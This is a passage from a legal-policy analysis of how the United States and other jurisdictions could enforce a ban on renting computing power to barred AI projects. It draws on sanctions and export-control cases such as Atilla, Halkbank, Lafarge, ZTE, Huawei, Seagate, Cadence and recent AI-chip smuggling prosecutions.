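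Dollar payments create another connection to the United States. When two foreign companies pay each other in dollars, the money usually passes through accounts their banks hold at US banks. If the payment benefits a sanctioned party, the US bank provides a forbidden service, and the foreign company may be liable for causing the bank's violation. In 2017 CSE TransTel, a telecommunications company in Singapore, and its parent agreed to pay OFAC about $12 million because of 104 transfers in dollars connected with its work in Iran. In the running example, six monthly payments in dollars could produce six such violations, while payments in euros or ringgit would probably produce none.

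US-origin goods remain subject to the EAR wherever they go. In a case that came before Pillard, a federal appeals judge in Washington, Arsalan Shemirani had pleaded guilty to conspiring to export American electronics and power equipment to Iran through Canada and Hong Kong. Nvidia's advanced chips are mostly made in Taiwan, however, so BIS also relies on its foreign direct product rule. A chip made abroad is subject to the EAR under this rule if:

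- it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a plant whose major equipment is; and
- it is going to a destination, company or use that the relevant version of the rule covers.

Nearly every plant that makes advanced chips uses some American equipment, so the US foreign direct product rule can cover chips that no American company designed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has enforced the rule against Seagate over hard drives sold to Huawei. In May 2025, BIS also warned that Huawei's Ascend AI chips had probably been made in violation of US export controls, and that companies using them without permission risked violating the controls too. BIS would have trouble enforcing those controls inside China, but a Malaysian provider that also buys Nvidia chips could lose access to them.

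Section 744.24 treats only some rentals as transfers of a chip. If Congress made remote access count as supply, a ban could apply to a Malaysian provider because of the chips it uses, even if a reseller paid it in ringgit rather than dollars.

### Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad

A company can easily avoid a control based on the customer's location by opening a subsidiary in another country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 31, 2026) therefore reminded exporters that they also need a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in D:5 countries, even when the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere outside the United States. A server maker that ships to ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, has to treat it as a Chinese customer.

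The requirement comes from the October 2023 rule on exports to third countries. A January 2025 rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to a different section of the EAR. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the January rule's new requirements. Exporters asked whether the older requirement had also lapsed, and according to the guidance it had not.

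Genuine data-center operators may continue to use, store, service and dispose of chips they already have, until BIS says otherwise. This exception avoids shutting down working data centers immediately, but it does little about subsidiaries that obtained chips during the confusion. The guidance covers shipments of hardware, so it did not settle whether such a subsidiary could rent computing power from someone else's data center. The law firm Crowell & Moring says exporters need to trace each customer's ultimate owners, wherever the customer operates.

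### Atilla and the threat of future sanctions

Unlike the rules above, secondary sanctions penalize foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party even if no American takes part, for example by closing their access to US banks. The government does not need to show that the foreigner broke US law. But a threat to cut off access is not a criminal prohibition, as the Second Circuit explained in *United States v. Atilla* (Sullivan, 2020).

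Mehmet Hakan Atilla was a deputy general manager of Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank that held accounts for Iran's central bank and national oil company. Prosecutors accused him of helping a gold trader, Reza Zarrab, to move billions of dollars in Iranian oil money out of the bank by disguising it as private trade and humanitarian purchases. Atilla also lied to US Treasury officials about the bank's gold business. Zarrab pleaded guilty and testified against him. In January 2018 a jury in New York convicted Atilla of bank fraud, conspiracy to violate IEEPA, and other offenses, and the judge later sentenced him to 32 months in prison.

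One of the two IEEPA theories that prosecutors gave the jury was that Atilla conspired to "evade or avoid" secondary sanctions that the Treasury might have imposed on Halkbank. On appeal they argued that "avoid" must mean something more than "evade", so the rules forbade any transaction designed to keep sanctions from being imposed. The court disagreed. It read the two words as having a single meaning, like "null and void", and added that nobody can "cause a violation" of a ban that doesn't exist yet. No prohibition applied to Halkbank's US accounts until the Treasury made a formal finding against the bank, which it never did.

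The other theory was that Atilla conspired to export services from the United States to Iran, because US banks carried out some of the dollar transfers. The court upheld his conviction on this ground. Both sides accepted that he had to know the scheme would use US banks. The evidence that he knew included the fact that he managed Halkbank's relations with those banks, and his statement to Treasury officials that Halkbank refused to make dollar transfers in matters involving Iran.

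If Congress only authorized the Treasury to punish foreign providers that served barred AI projects, a provider would not violate IEEPA merely by hiding its customer to escape punishment. To make the provider criminally liable, Congress would have to forbid the supply itself. TURBOFAC's *OFAC United States v. Atilla appeal*, a sanctions lawyers' commentary, suggests that the court's reasoning would also limit charges against other foreigners accused of evading secondary sanctions.

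The provider could still be prosecuted for lying. The Second Circuit also upheld Atilla's conviction for conspiring to defraud the United States, a crime that covers agreements to obstruct a government agency's lawful work by dishonest means. If executives in Kuala Lumpur agreed to give BIS a false customer list, prosecutors could bring this charge even if the rental was legal. They would not have to prove that the government lost money or property.

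### Halkbank's prosecution ends in a diplomatic deal

Prosecutors charged Halkbank itself in 2019, alleging that it had secretly moved $20 billion in restricted Iranian funds. The bank claimed immunity as an arm of the Turkish state. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act does not protect state-owned companies from criminal prosecution. The Second Circuit later rejected the bank's remaining immunity argument, and in October 2025 the Supreme Court let that decision stand.

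The case never reached a jury. In March 2026 the Justice Department agreed to drop it if Halkbank stopped all transactions benefiting Iran and hired an outside monitor, according to Cyprus Mail's *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey's Halkbank* (2026). The bank paid nothing and admitted no crime. Bloomberg Law's *US Deal With Halkbank Questioned by Judge, Terror Victim Group* (2026) reported that Judge Richard Berman questioned the terms after a group representing American terrorism victims objected. He dismissed the charges on June 17, 2026. Prosecutors had asked for dismissal "with prejudice", which means they cannot bring the same charges again, according to Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026).

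Prosecutors told the court that Turkey had helped negotiate the ceasefire between Israel and Hamas and the release of hostages. The State Department considered a commitment to resolve the Halkbank case "an important component of those diplomatic discussions", according to a declaration quoted in Courthouse News' *US drops case against Turkish bank charged with laundering billions to Iran*. A government that owns a cloud provider might likewise offer help with another crisis if the United States dropped its case against the provider, and a president might reasonably accept. Atilla got no such deal, and he had served his sentence and been deported to Turkey years before the bank's case ended.

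### Lafarge's punishment in two countries

Lafarge, a French cement company, paid the Islamic State and other armed groups in 2013 and 2014 to keep its plant in northern Syria running. In 2022 it pleaded guilty in New York to conspiring to provide material support to designated terrorist organizations and agreed to pay $778 million, most of it as forfeiture. It was the first company to face this charge in the United States, according to MCAC's *French cement maker convicted of financing terror groups* (2026).

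Most of Lafarge's conduct took place in France and Syria. US prosecutors relied on connections to the United States that included dollar transfers through New York banks and executives' use of email accounts with American providers. Both could easily appear in a compute rental. But because Lafarge pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether these connections were sufficient.

On April 13, 2026, a Paris court convicted Lafarge and several former executives and intermediaries. It found that the company had paid the groups and their intermediaries almost €5.6 million and had violated international sanctions. The court sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison and fined the company €1.125 million, or about $1.3 million (Schumacher, *France*, 2026). The fine was the maximum available (Kiefer and Lavite, *An unprecedented verdict*, 2026). The court also ordered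 the confiscation of €30 million, or $35.1 million, in assets (Al Jazeera, *French court rules cement giant Lafarge guilty of funding Syrian terrorism*, 2026).

The American penalty was about 600 times the French terrorism fine and more than 20 times the fine and confiscation combined. But the French court imprisoned executives, while the 2022 plea imposed only a financial penalty on the company. A compute provider's home country may be better able to punish the people who approved a rental, because it can arrest them and obtain their records without another government's help. It also needs large enough fines, because a company could treat a maximum of about €1 million as a minor expense.

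### How far Congress can extend a ban

US courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Without such an indication, courts ask whether the conduct the statute mainly concerns happened in the country. A dollar transfer through New York may count as domestic conduct even if everyone who ordered it was abroad, but it would be much harder to argue this for computing power rented in Kuala Lumpur and paid for in ringgit.

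Section 2339B avoids this problem because subsection (d) expressly provides for jurisdiction abroad. It covers an offender who:

- is a US national or permanent resident, or a stateless person who usually lives in the United States;
- acts at least partly in the United States, or commits an offense that affects US interstate or foreign commerce;
- acts entirely abroad but later comes to, or is brought to, the United States; or
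- aids or conspires with somebody already covered.

A compute law with the same clause would let federal agents arrest the Malaysian provider's chief executive while she changed planes in Los Angeles, even if her chips, customers and bank were all foreign. This is probably the most powerful connection a drafter could copy, because changing currencies or suppliers wouldn't protect her. She would have to stay away from the United States and countries that would extradite her.

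A foreign provider charged with this crime would probably object that prosecuting her violates due process. Some federal appeals courts, including the Second Circuit, require a sufficient connection between a foreign defendant and the United States so that the prosecution is not arbitrary or fundamentally unfair. Prosecutors can meet that test more easily against an arms dealer who agrees to supply weapons for killing Americans than against someone who rents out computer chips. They could argue that the project endangered the United States and that the provider knew why it was listed, but her lawyers could reply that she wanted only the rental income. Atilla also raised due-process and extraterritoriality arguments, but the Second Circuit resolved his challenge to the secondary-sanctions theory on the text of the rules.

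Civil enforcement may face fewer constitutional obstacles. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that required two Palestinian bodies to answer terrorism victims' suits in US courts. It held that the Fifth Amendment limits federal courts' power over foreign defendants less tightly than the Fourteenth Amendment limits state courts' power. The Court did not decide whether Congress could forbid what the defendants did abroad.

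### European and British supply bans

The European Union already restricts renting out computing power more directly than section 744.24 does. Its 19th package of sanctions against Russia, adopted in October 2025, bans providing AI services and high-performance computing to the Russian government and Russian entities. Crowell & Moring's *EU adopts 19th sanctions package against Russia* (2025) says the banned services include access to AI models, to platforms for training, fine-tuning or running them, and to "graphic processing unit-accelerated computing". Because the ban is on the service, it applies even if the provider's chips never leave the EU.

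The EU ban treats subsidiaries more leniently than BIS does. The European Commission's *Provision of services* (2026), a set of answers to companies' questions, explains that an EU company may generally serve a Russian company's subsidiary outside Russia unless the service would actually benefit the Russian parent. An EU cloud firm could therefore rent chips to a Moscow laboratory's Dubai office for the office's own work, but not to train a model for the parent laboratory. This rule is fairer to independent subsidiaries than a headquarters test, but harder to enforce, since the cloud firm may not be able to see where the finished model goes.

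EU sanctions bind companies established in the EU, including Russian-owned ones, and EU citizens abroad. The EU pressures people and companies outside its jurisdiction by adding them to its sanctions lists. The European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025) announced trade restrictions on 17 organizations in China, India and Thailand for supporting Russia's military industry or helping it get around sanctions. Mondaq's *EU Council Adopts 21st Sanctions Package Against Russia* reported that the July 2026 package froze the assets of companies in the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and China. These measures work much like US secondary sanctions, some of which the EU has long objected to.

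Until recently, EU countries differed widely in how they punished sanctions violations. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1226* (2024) required all of them except Denmark to make intentional violations crimes by May 2025. They must also criminalize violations committed with "serious negligence" if these involve trade in military goods or listed dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), or related brokering or technical help. Each country interprets "serious negligence" under its own law.

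The wording leaves a gap for negligent rentals. A broker who arranged a forbidden sale of listed dual-use chips through serious negligence could be committing a crime. A cloud firm that rented out the same chips with the same negligence would probably be providing a service under a separate clause, which criminalizes only intentional violations. A prosecutor could argue that the rental was a service "relating to" the chips, but the point seems open. A compute law should apply the same fault standard to selling and renting out chips, since either can supply the same training run.

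For forbidden services worth at least €100,000, an individual's maximum sentence must be at least five years. For companies, each country must set the maximum fine no lower than either 5 percent of worldwide turnover or €40 million. The choice matters a great deal for small providers. For a company with Nscale's 2025 revenue:

$33,000,000 × 0.05 = $1,650,000

The percentage-based fine is less than a fifth of the $8.64 million rental price, whereas €40 million is more than the company's annual revenue. If a country chose the percentage and did not also confiscate the proceeds, a young cloud firm could still profit from the crime.

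Countries may exempt violations worth less than €10,000. At the exchange rate in Al Jazeera's report, the self-service account with eight chips would cost about €9,850 for 30 days, just under the limit. But the directive requires countries to add up linked violations of the same kind by the same offender, so a provider that knowingly opened 125 accounts for one project could not claim the exemption for each account separately.

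Britain has moved closer to the American system of fines without fault. Since June 15, 2022, its Treasury's sanctions office has been able to fine a person for violating financial sanctions without proving that they knew or had reasonable cause to suspect they were doing so, though a criminal conviction still requires that proof. The law originally capped these fines at the greater of £1 million or half the value of the violation. If the running example violated financial sanctions, that cap would be $4.32 million, compared with $17.28 million under IEEPA. The EU's Russia regulation is more lenient, since it protects people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking it.

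British sanctions apply to anyone's conduct in the United Kingdom and to British people and companies anywhere. They would cover a London cloud company with chips in Norway, but not a Norwegian company with chips in Malaysia.

### When another government forbids compliance

A foreign government that objects to the US ban may forbid its providers to comply with it. The EU's blocking statute, adopted in 1996 and extended in 2018, forbids EU companies to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if not complying would seriously damage its interests or the EU's.

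*Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021) concerned a service quite similar to cloud computing. Telekom Deutschland provided telephone and internet connections for an Iranian state bank's operations in Germany. When the United States put the bank back on its sanctions list in November 2018, the company canceled the contracts early without giving a reason. Its parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States.

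The EU's Court of Justice held that the blocking statute applied even though no US authority had ordered Telekom Deutschland to cancel. A company may normally end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was complying with the blocked sanctions, it must prove it had another reason. A court can cancel the termination unless that would burden the company disproportionately, considering the losses it risks in the United States and whether it asked the Commission for permission.

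Germany could fine a company up to €500,000 for violating the EU's blocking statute. Losing US customers or chip supplies would cost a large provider far more, so many companies will quietly follow US sanctions and give another reason for dropping a customer. The statute wouldn't cover a new US compute ban unless the EU added the ban to the statute's list, which it could do if Washington barred a European laboratory without European agreement. China has had its own rules against complying with foreign sanctions since 2021, and it would have an obvious reason to use them if the barred project were Chinese.

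### When nothing in the rental is American

The table shows what remains if the Malaysian provider removes its American connections one at a time. It assumes that the United States has used IEEPA to forbid supplying the listed project and that the provider knows who its customer is.

| Version of the rental | What US authorities could probably use |
|---|---|
| The reseller pays in dollars through a New York bank | A charge of causing the bank's violation, if the provider knew that a US bank would handle the payment and that this was illegal |
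| The reseller pays in euros for Nvidia chips | Export controls, if they cover the rental |
| The reseller pays in euros for Chinese chips, and an American manager approves the deal | A case against the manager, and possibly one against the provider for causing her violation |
| The reseller pays in euros for Chinese chips, and no American is involved | Possibly the foreign direct product rule; otherwise secondary sanctions or listing the provider |

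A clause like section 2339B(d) would also allow the United States to prosecute individuals in any of these cases if they came to the country. Extradition would be uncertain, because most countries surrender suspects only for conduct that is also a crime under their own law, and supplying a project on an American list may not be.

Secondary sanctions work in the last case only if the provider needs something from the United States or its allies. A provider with Chinese chips, local customers and no US bank accounts would lose little if sanctioned. The threat is also weaker against a provider set up to serve one project, because it can close after six months and reopen under another name.

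An international agreement could fill most of these gaps by requiring each member to make it a crime to supply computing power to barred AI projects. Malaysia could then investigate the provider under Malaysian law, wherever the chips were made and whatever currency the reseller used. Extradition would be easier if members' laws forbade the same conduct. Members would also have little reason to use blocking laws against a ban they had all accepted. The 1999 United Nations convention on terrorist financing provides a model because it requires a member that finds a suspect in its territory to either extradite that person or consider prosecuting them.

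An agreement would also help with the due-process objection. In *United States v. Ali* (2013), the D.C. Circuit allowed hostage-taking charges against a Somali man who had negotiated for pirates, partly because a treaty against hostage-taking had put foreigners on notice that any member might prosecute them. A compute treaty could give providers the same notice, especially if the provider's own country had joined it. Members would need a rule on who prosecutes first. Under the EU directive, countries with overlapping jurisdiction cooperate to choose which of them will prosecute. A similar rule would spare a provider several trials over the same rental.

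The agreement would still depend on each government's willingness to enforce it. A member could drop a case for diplomatic reasons, as the United States did with Halkbank, unless the agreement let another member take it over. Countries outside the agreement could legally host providers that serve barred projects. Members could respond by restricting chip exports to a country that repeatedly hosted such projects. The EU has similarly stopped exports of certain machine tools and radios to Kyrgyzstan because they might end up in Russia, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens sanctions on Russia's 'shadow fleet,' energy trade loopholes*. Restricting chip exports would also hurt lawful buyers in that country, so members would need good evidence that its government was tolerating the hosting.

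## What cases against hardware suppliers have shown

No public US case appears to have punished a company solely for renting out computing power, so the closest evidence of how suppliers respond to a ban comes from hardware sales. Some sellers were among the world's largest technology companies, and others were small firms that allegedly moved AI chips to China through third countries.

### ZTE and the order that stopped its business

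From 2010 to 2016, the Chinese phone and network equipment maker ZTE supplied Iran with systems containing American parts without the required licenses. The Justice Department valued the parts at about $32 million. BIS also counted 283 shipments to North Korea.

Prosecutors had little trouble proving knowledge because ZTE's managers had discussed US export law in internal memos and proposed using other companies to conceal ZTE's role. ZTE also resumed sales to Iran while US agencies were investigating it, and hid the new sales from the outside lawyers who were answering the agencies' questions.

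In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate IEEPA, obstructing justice and making a false statement. It agreed to $1.19 billion in criminal and civil penalties, and paid $892 million after BIS suspended $300 million. The court put it on probation with an outside monitor. BIS could also impose a seven-year denial order if ZTE broke the agreement. A denial order forbids anyone to supply a company with items covered by US export controls, or to service the ones it has.

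ZTE broke the agreement almost at once. It had told BIS that it was disciplining 39 employees involved in the scheme. It dismissed four senior employees but paid the other 35 their full bonuses, and admitted this only after BIS asked for proof. On April 15, 2018, BIS activated the denial order, which cut ZTE off from the American companies that supplied its processors, optical parts and phone software. On May 9, ZTE announced that its main operations had ceased.

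President Trump then said he wanted ZTE back in business because too many people in China were losing their jobs. Under a new settlement in June, ZTE paid another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow. It replaced its board and senior managers and agreed to keep a compliance team chosen by BIS in place for ten years. BIS lifted the order on July 13. The Senate voted to restore it in the defense bill, but Congress left that provision out of the final version.

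### Huawei's conviction after almost eight years

Huawei, a larger Chinese maker of network equipment, fought its case. In January 2019 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn announced charges that it had deceived banks about its business in Iran, which it allegedly ran through a Hong Kong company called Skycom. According to Business Standard's *US judge rules Huawei to face criminal charges over tech theft*, prosecutors alleged that Skycom stood to benefit from more than $100 million of transfers through the US financial system. In February 2020 prosecutors brought a broader 16-count indictment that added charges of racketeering and conspiracy to steal trade secrets.

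Canadian police arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, in December 2018 at the request of the United States. The evidence against her included a 2013 presentation in which she told a banker that Skycom was merely a business partner. In September 2021 she signed an agreement acknowledging that her statements to the bank were untrue. She paid no fine and flew home to China, and a court dismissed the charges against her in 2022.

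Huawei's trial began in September 2026 on a shorter list of charges. Bishop (2026), in *Huawei's Long-Awaited NY RICO Trial Moved To Fall*, described the case as one of two criminal cases against the company in the United States. On November 24 the jury found Huawei and three affiliates guilty on 10 of 12 counts and acquitted Huawei of racketeering and conspiring to obstruct justice. The convictions include bank fraud, conspiring to steal trade secrets and violating IEEPA, according to TelecomTV's *Huawei convicted of fraud, IP theft, but not organised crime*. Huawei plans to appeal, and the judge will sentence it in September 2027.

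Huawei's lawyers blamed isolated episodes involving a few of its more than 200,000 employees, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026). That argument may have helped against the racketeering charge, where prosecutors portrayed the whole company as corrupt. It is a weak defense to an ordinary charge, where one employee's crime can be enough to convict the company, so a large cloud firm could not rely on its size either.

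Huawei may have to pay billions of dollars, but the trial came too late to stop the conduct that led to it. Export restrictions took effect faster. BIS put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019 and the next year tightened the rules on chips made for it. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30 percent in 2021, though it had recovered most of the loss by 2024. The company has since expanded into chipmaking and now offers Chinese AI developers an alternative to Nvidia (Frank 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). Cutting off a company that large can therefore give it and its government a reason to replace American suppliers. A country could do that over several years, which is too long for a barred project with a six-month training plan.

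### Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials

Seagate sold Huawei more than 7.4 million hard drives, worth about $1.1 billion, between August 2020 and September 2021. BIS had just extended its foreign direct product rule to more of the goods that Huawei bought. Seagate's two main competitors stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate continued and became Huawei's only hard drive supplier. Seagate knew who its customer was, and the dispute was about whether the new rule covered its drives. Seagate said it had believed the sales were legal.

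In April 2023 Seagate agreed to a civil penalty of $300 million, payable at $15 million a quarter for five years. It also had to undergo compliance audits, and BIS imposed a suspended denial order. Prosecutors brought no criminal charge. The government did not explain why, but Seagate's reading of the rule would have made willfulness hard to prove.

Cadence, a California company that makes software and hardware for designing chips, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to violate export controls. It had sold about $45 million of products to China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List and which BIS had linked to supercomputers for nuclear weapons research. Some orders came in the name of another organization. According to the Justice Department, a sales manager at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary told colleagues in an email to use the other name in English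 because the subject was "too sensitive". Prosecutors could use that email to argue that employees knew who the customer was and that the sales were illegal.

Cadence paid about $140 million in criminal and civil penalties and accepted three years of probation. The plea covered only the company. As in the running example, the name on the account was not the real user's. Unlike in that example, Cadence's own staff kept up the pretense.

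Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, settled with the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in February 2026 for about $252 million. BIS said the company and its Korean subsidiary had made 56 unlicensed shipments, worth about $126 million, to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The machines went through South Korea for assembly. The penalty was twice the value of the shipments, the legal maximum. However, the company said the Justice Department had closed its own investigation without taking action.

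### Prosecutions over AI chips

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips to China. The evidence included false shipping documents and payments traced to China. PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation* reported that authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, and that Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors charged two other men, accusing them of separate schemes with a logistics company in Hong Kong and an AI company in China.

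The Super Micro cases involve far larger sums. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker with conspiring to divert its servers to China:

- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, pleaded not guilty. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reported that his trial will begin in March 2027.
- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, is a fugitive.
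- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

Sun's plea is the only reported US conviction in the affair so far. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in spring 2025. The indictment calls Sun a "fixer" and accuses him of lying to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection of servers that had already gone to China. If the case against Liaw reaches a jury, the central question will probably be what he knew.

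Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, but its shares plunged after the March indictment. A federal grand jury has subpoenaed the company, and Gerut reported that Taiwanese authorities detained four of its employees for questioning. Super Micro said that an investigation led by its independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, and it dismissed some employees.

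Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, was arrested on October 1, 2026. The Department of Justice accuses him of sending restricted servers to China through other countries with false paperwork (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). He faces charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. According to NDTV Profit, prosecutors say Lui knew the chips were subject to export controls. No verdict or plea has been reported.

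The indictment relies heavily on emails and bank records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. One order, worth about $7.6 million, was for 27 servers with H100 chips. A packing list showed Malaysia as the destination, but an alleged co-conspirator later wrote to a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. Earthmade also allegedly received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia. Prosecutors can use such evidence to trace both the goods and the money. Rented chips don't move, so investigators of a rental would depend more on payments, messages and login records.

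### Megaspeed and the limits of a private blacklist

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose ownership is uncertain, shows how slowly a case can develop even when the authorities have a suspect. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into the company in 2024. Singapore began investigating it in February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. MeriTalk reported that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in June. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation.

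Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). No charges were public as of December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

Nvidia's refusal to sell may have had little effect. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Megaspeed was blacklisted. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission. If the report is correct, a blacklist that names a parent company has to cover its subsidiaries too, and a company needs to know whether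 the government wants it to stop shipping or continue while investigators watch.

The government was slower than Nvidia to impose a formal restriction. In Milwaukee Sun's *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen's testimony*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the lack of enforcement the "real scandal". Townhall's *Howard Lutnick Agrees to Testify on NVIDIA* (2026) reported that Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed in late November 2026. An investigation can justify some delay, because a public listing warns the suspect. But in a delay of more than a year, a barred project could complete two training runs of the length in the running example.

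Nvidia's own position depends on what it knew. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China but said that Nvidia had not known (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). A Republican senator has demanded the letters that the Commerce Department sent to Nvidia. The letters would matter most if they named particular buyers. Prosecutors have reportedly subpoenaed Nvidia in smuggling cases as a witness rather than a target.

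### Penalties and the value of the goods

The table compares what each defendant paid or lost with the value of the goods. The ratios are rough because agencies count value differently, and the ZTE figure excludes some of the conduct that its penalty covered.

| Case | Value of the goods | Money paid or seized | Ratio | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2017 | $32 million in US parts for Iran | $892 million | 28 | None |
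| Seagate, 2023 | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.27 | None |
| Cadence, 2025 | $45 million | $140 million | 3.1 | None |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | $126 million | $252 million | 2.0 | None |
| Operation Gatekeeper, 2025 | $160 million | More than $50 million | 0.3 | Up to 10 years for Hsu |
| Super Micro cases, 2026 | $2.5 billion (alleged) | Not yet decided | – | Up to 20 years on the main charge |
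| Lui, 2026 | $300 million (alleged) | Not yet decided | – | More than 20 years if convicted on every charge |

Huawei is missing because it has not been sentenced and the charges concern several kinds of conduct. Including the second $1 billion would raise ZTE's ratio to 59, but ZTE paid that money for lying to BIS and to regain access to American parts.

Maximum prison terms are a poor guide to actual sentences. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026). That is less than a quarter of the 56 months Virgil Griffith received for his lecture in North Korea.

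### What seems to have changed suppliers' behavior

Loss of supply had the clearest effect. ZTE went on misleading BIS after agreeing to one of the largest export-control penalties in history. But less than three months after a denial order cut it off from its American suppliers, it had replaced its leadership and paid another $1 billion. The order worked because ZTE could not quickly replace those suppliers. A cloud firm that needs a steady flow of Nvidia chips would be just as vulnerable, but a reseller that owns no machines would not.

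Fines work only if they are large compared with the profit and the chance of getting caught. BIS estimated that Seagate's penalty was more than twice its net profit on the sales. Suppose that the profit was $150 million. A company that cared only about money would then expect to gain from the same sales whenever it saw less than an even chance of a penalty:

$150 million − (0.5 × $300 million) = 0

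Seagate sold openly to a famous customer, so BIS was likely to find out. A rental hidden behind a reseller is much harder to detect. If the cloud firm in the running example earned a 30 percent margin on its $8.64 million rental, its profit would be $2,592,000. A fine of 27 percent of the rental price, the ratio in Seagate's case, would be about $2.33 million, so the firm would still make a small profit even if the government caught it every time. With the maximum fine of $17.28 million, the firm would lose money on average once the chance of being fined exceeded 15 percent.

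There is little evidence yet on whether prison deters chip smuggling, because most of the cases are recent and few defendants have been sentenced. According to the Super Micro indictment, Sun lied to the inspector in December 2025, the same month the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper. The publicity evidently didn't deter everyone already involved, though one defendant's conduct is weak evidence of how others will act.

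Much of the trade also seems to escape prosecution. The Justice and Commerce departments said in November that they had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration, as Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* reported. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, according to the blog post *Chip Smuggling* (2026). At the $50,000 per chip in the order that Liu described, the low estimate alone would be worth:

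290,000 × $50,000 = $14.5 billion

The three groups of AI-chip cases in the table involve about $3 billion, roughly a fifth of that amount. The real share could be higher, since $50,000 is a smuggler's price and newer chips often provide the same computing power for less. The share would be much lower at the high estimate.

Monitors have a mixed record. ZTE had a monitor under its 2017 plea, but its false statements about disciplining employees came to light because BIS requested documents. In 2018, ZTE was put under stricter supervision, but it also had to replace its board and faced another denial order that BIS could activate, so it is hard to tell which measure kept the company compliant. A monitor would probably be more useful at a cloud firm than at a chip seller, because a rental continues for months and the monitor could stop it partway through.

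An earlier conviction did not prevent later smuggling accusations against Super Micro. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, notes that the company had violated export controls in a case involving Iran. It pleaded guilty in 2006 and paid a criminal fine of $150,000. Because the fine was small and the case is two decades old, it is better evidence about weak penalties than about convictions in general.

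Government policy can also weaken deterrence. When prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump was allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 was one of the chips that Hsu's group had tried to smuggle. IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling'* reported that the Commerce Department has approved sales of more than 850,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. Legal sales reduce the profit in smuggling, but they make it harder to persuade a broker or a jury that the same chips are too dangerous to export. A ban on supplying particular projects would have less of this problem if the government never licensed supply to any of them.

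### Why companies settle and middlemen face prison

Large companies usually settle because they have more to lose from a trial than from a fine. Seagate could spread its $300 million penalty over five years, whereas a denial order could have cut it off from technology it needed every day. Agencies may also reduce the penalty for companies that share their records and cooperate with investigators. Huawei had less reason to settle because the United States had already cut it off from much of what a settlement would normally protect.

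Prosecutors also have a harder time finding one person in a large company who knew both the customer and the law. At Cadence the sales staff were in China, and at Applied Materials part of the work took place in Korea. At a small firm, the owner often negotiates the purchase, signs the export papers and receives the money. Lui's indictment describes such a case. Liaw's prosecution is unusual because it targets a senior figure at a large manufacturer, and a conviction could frighten executives more than another corporate fine would.

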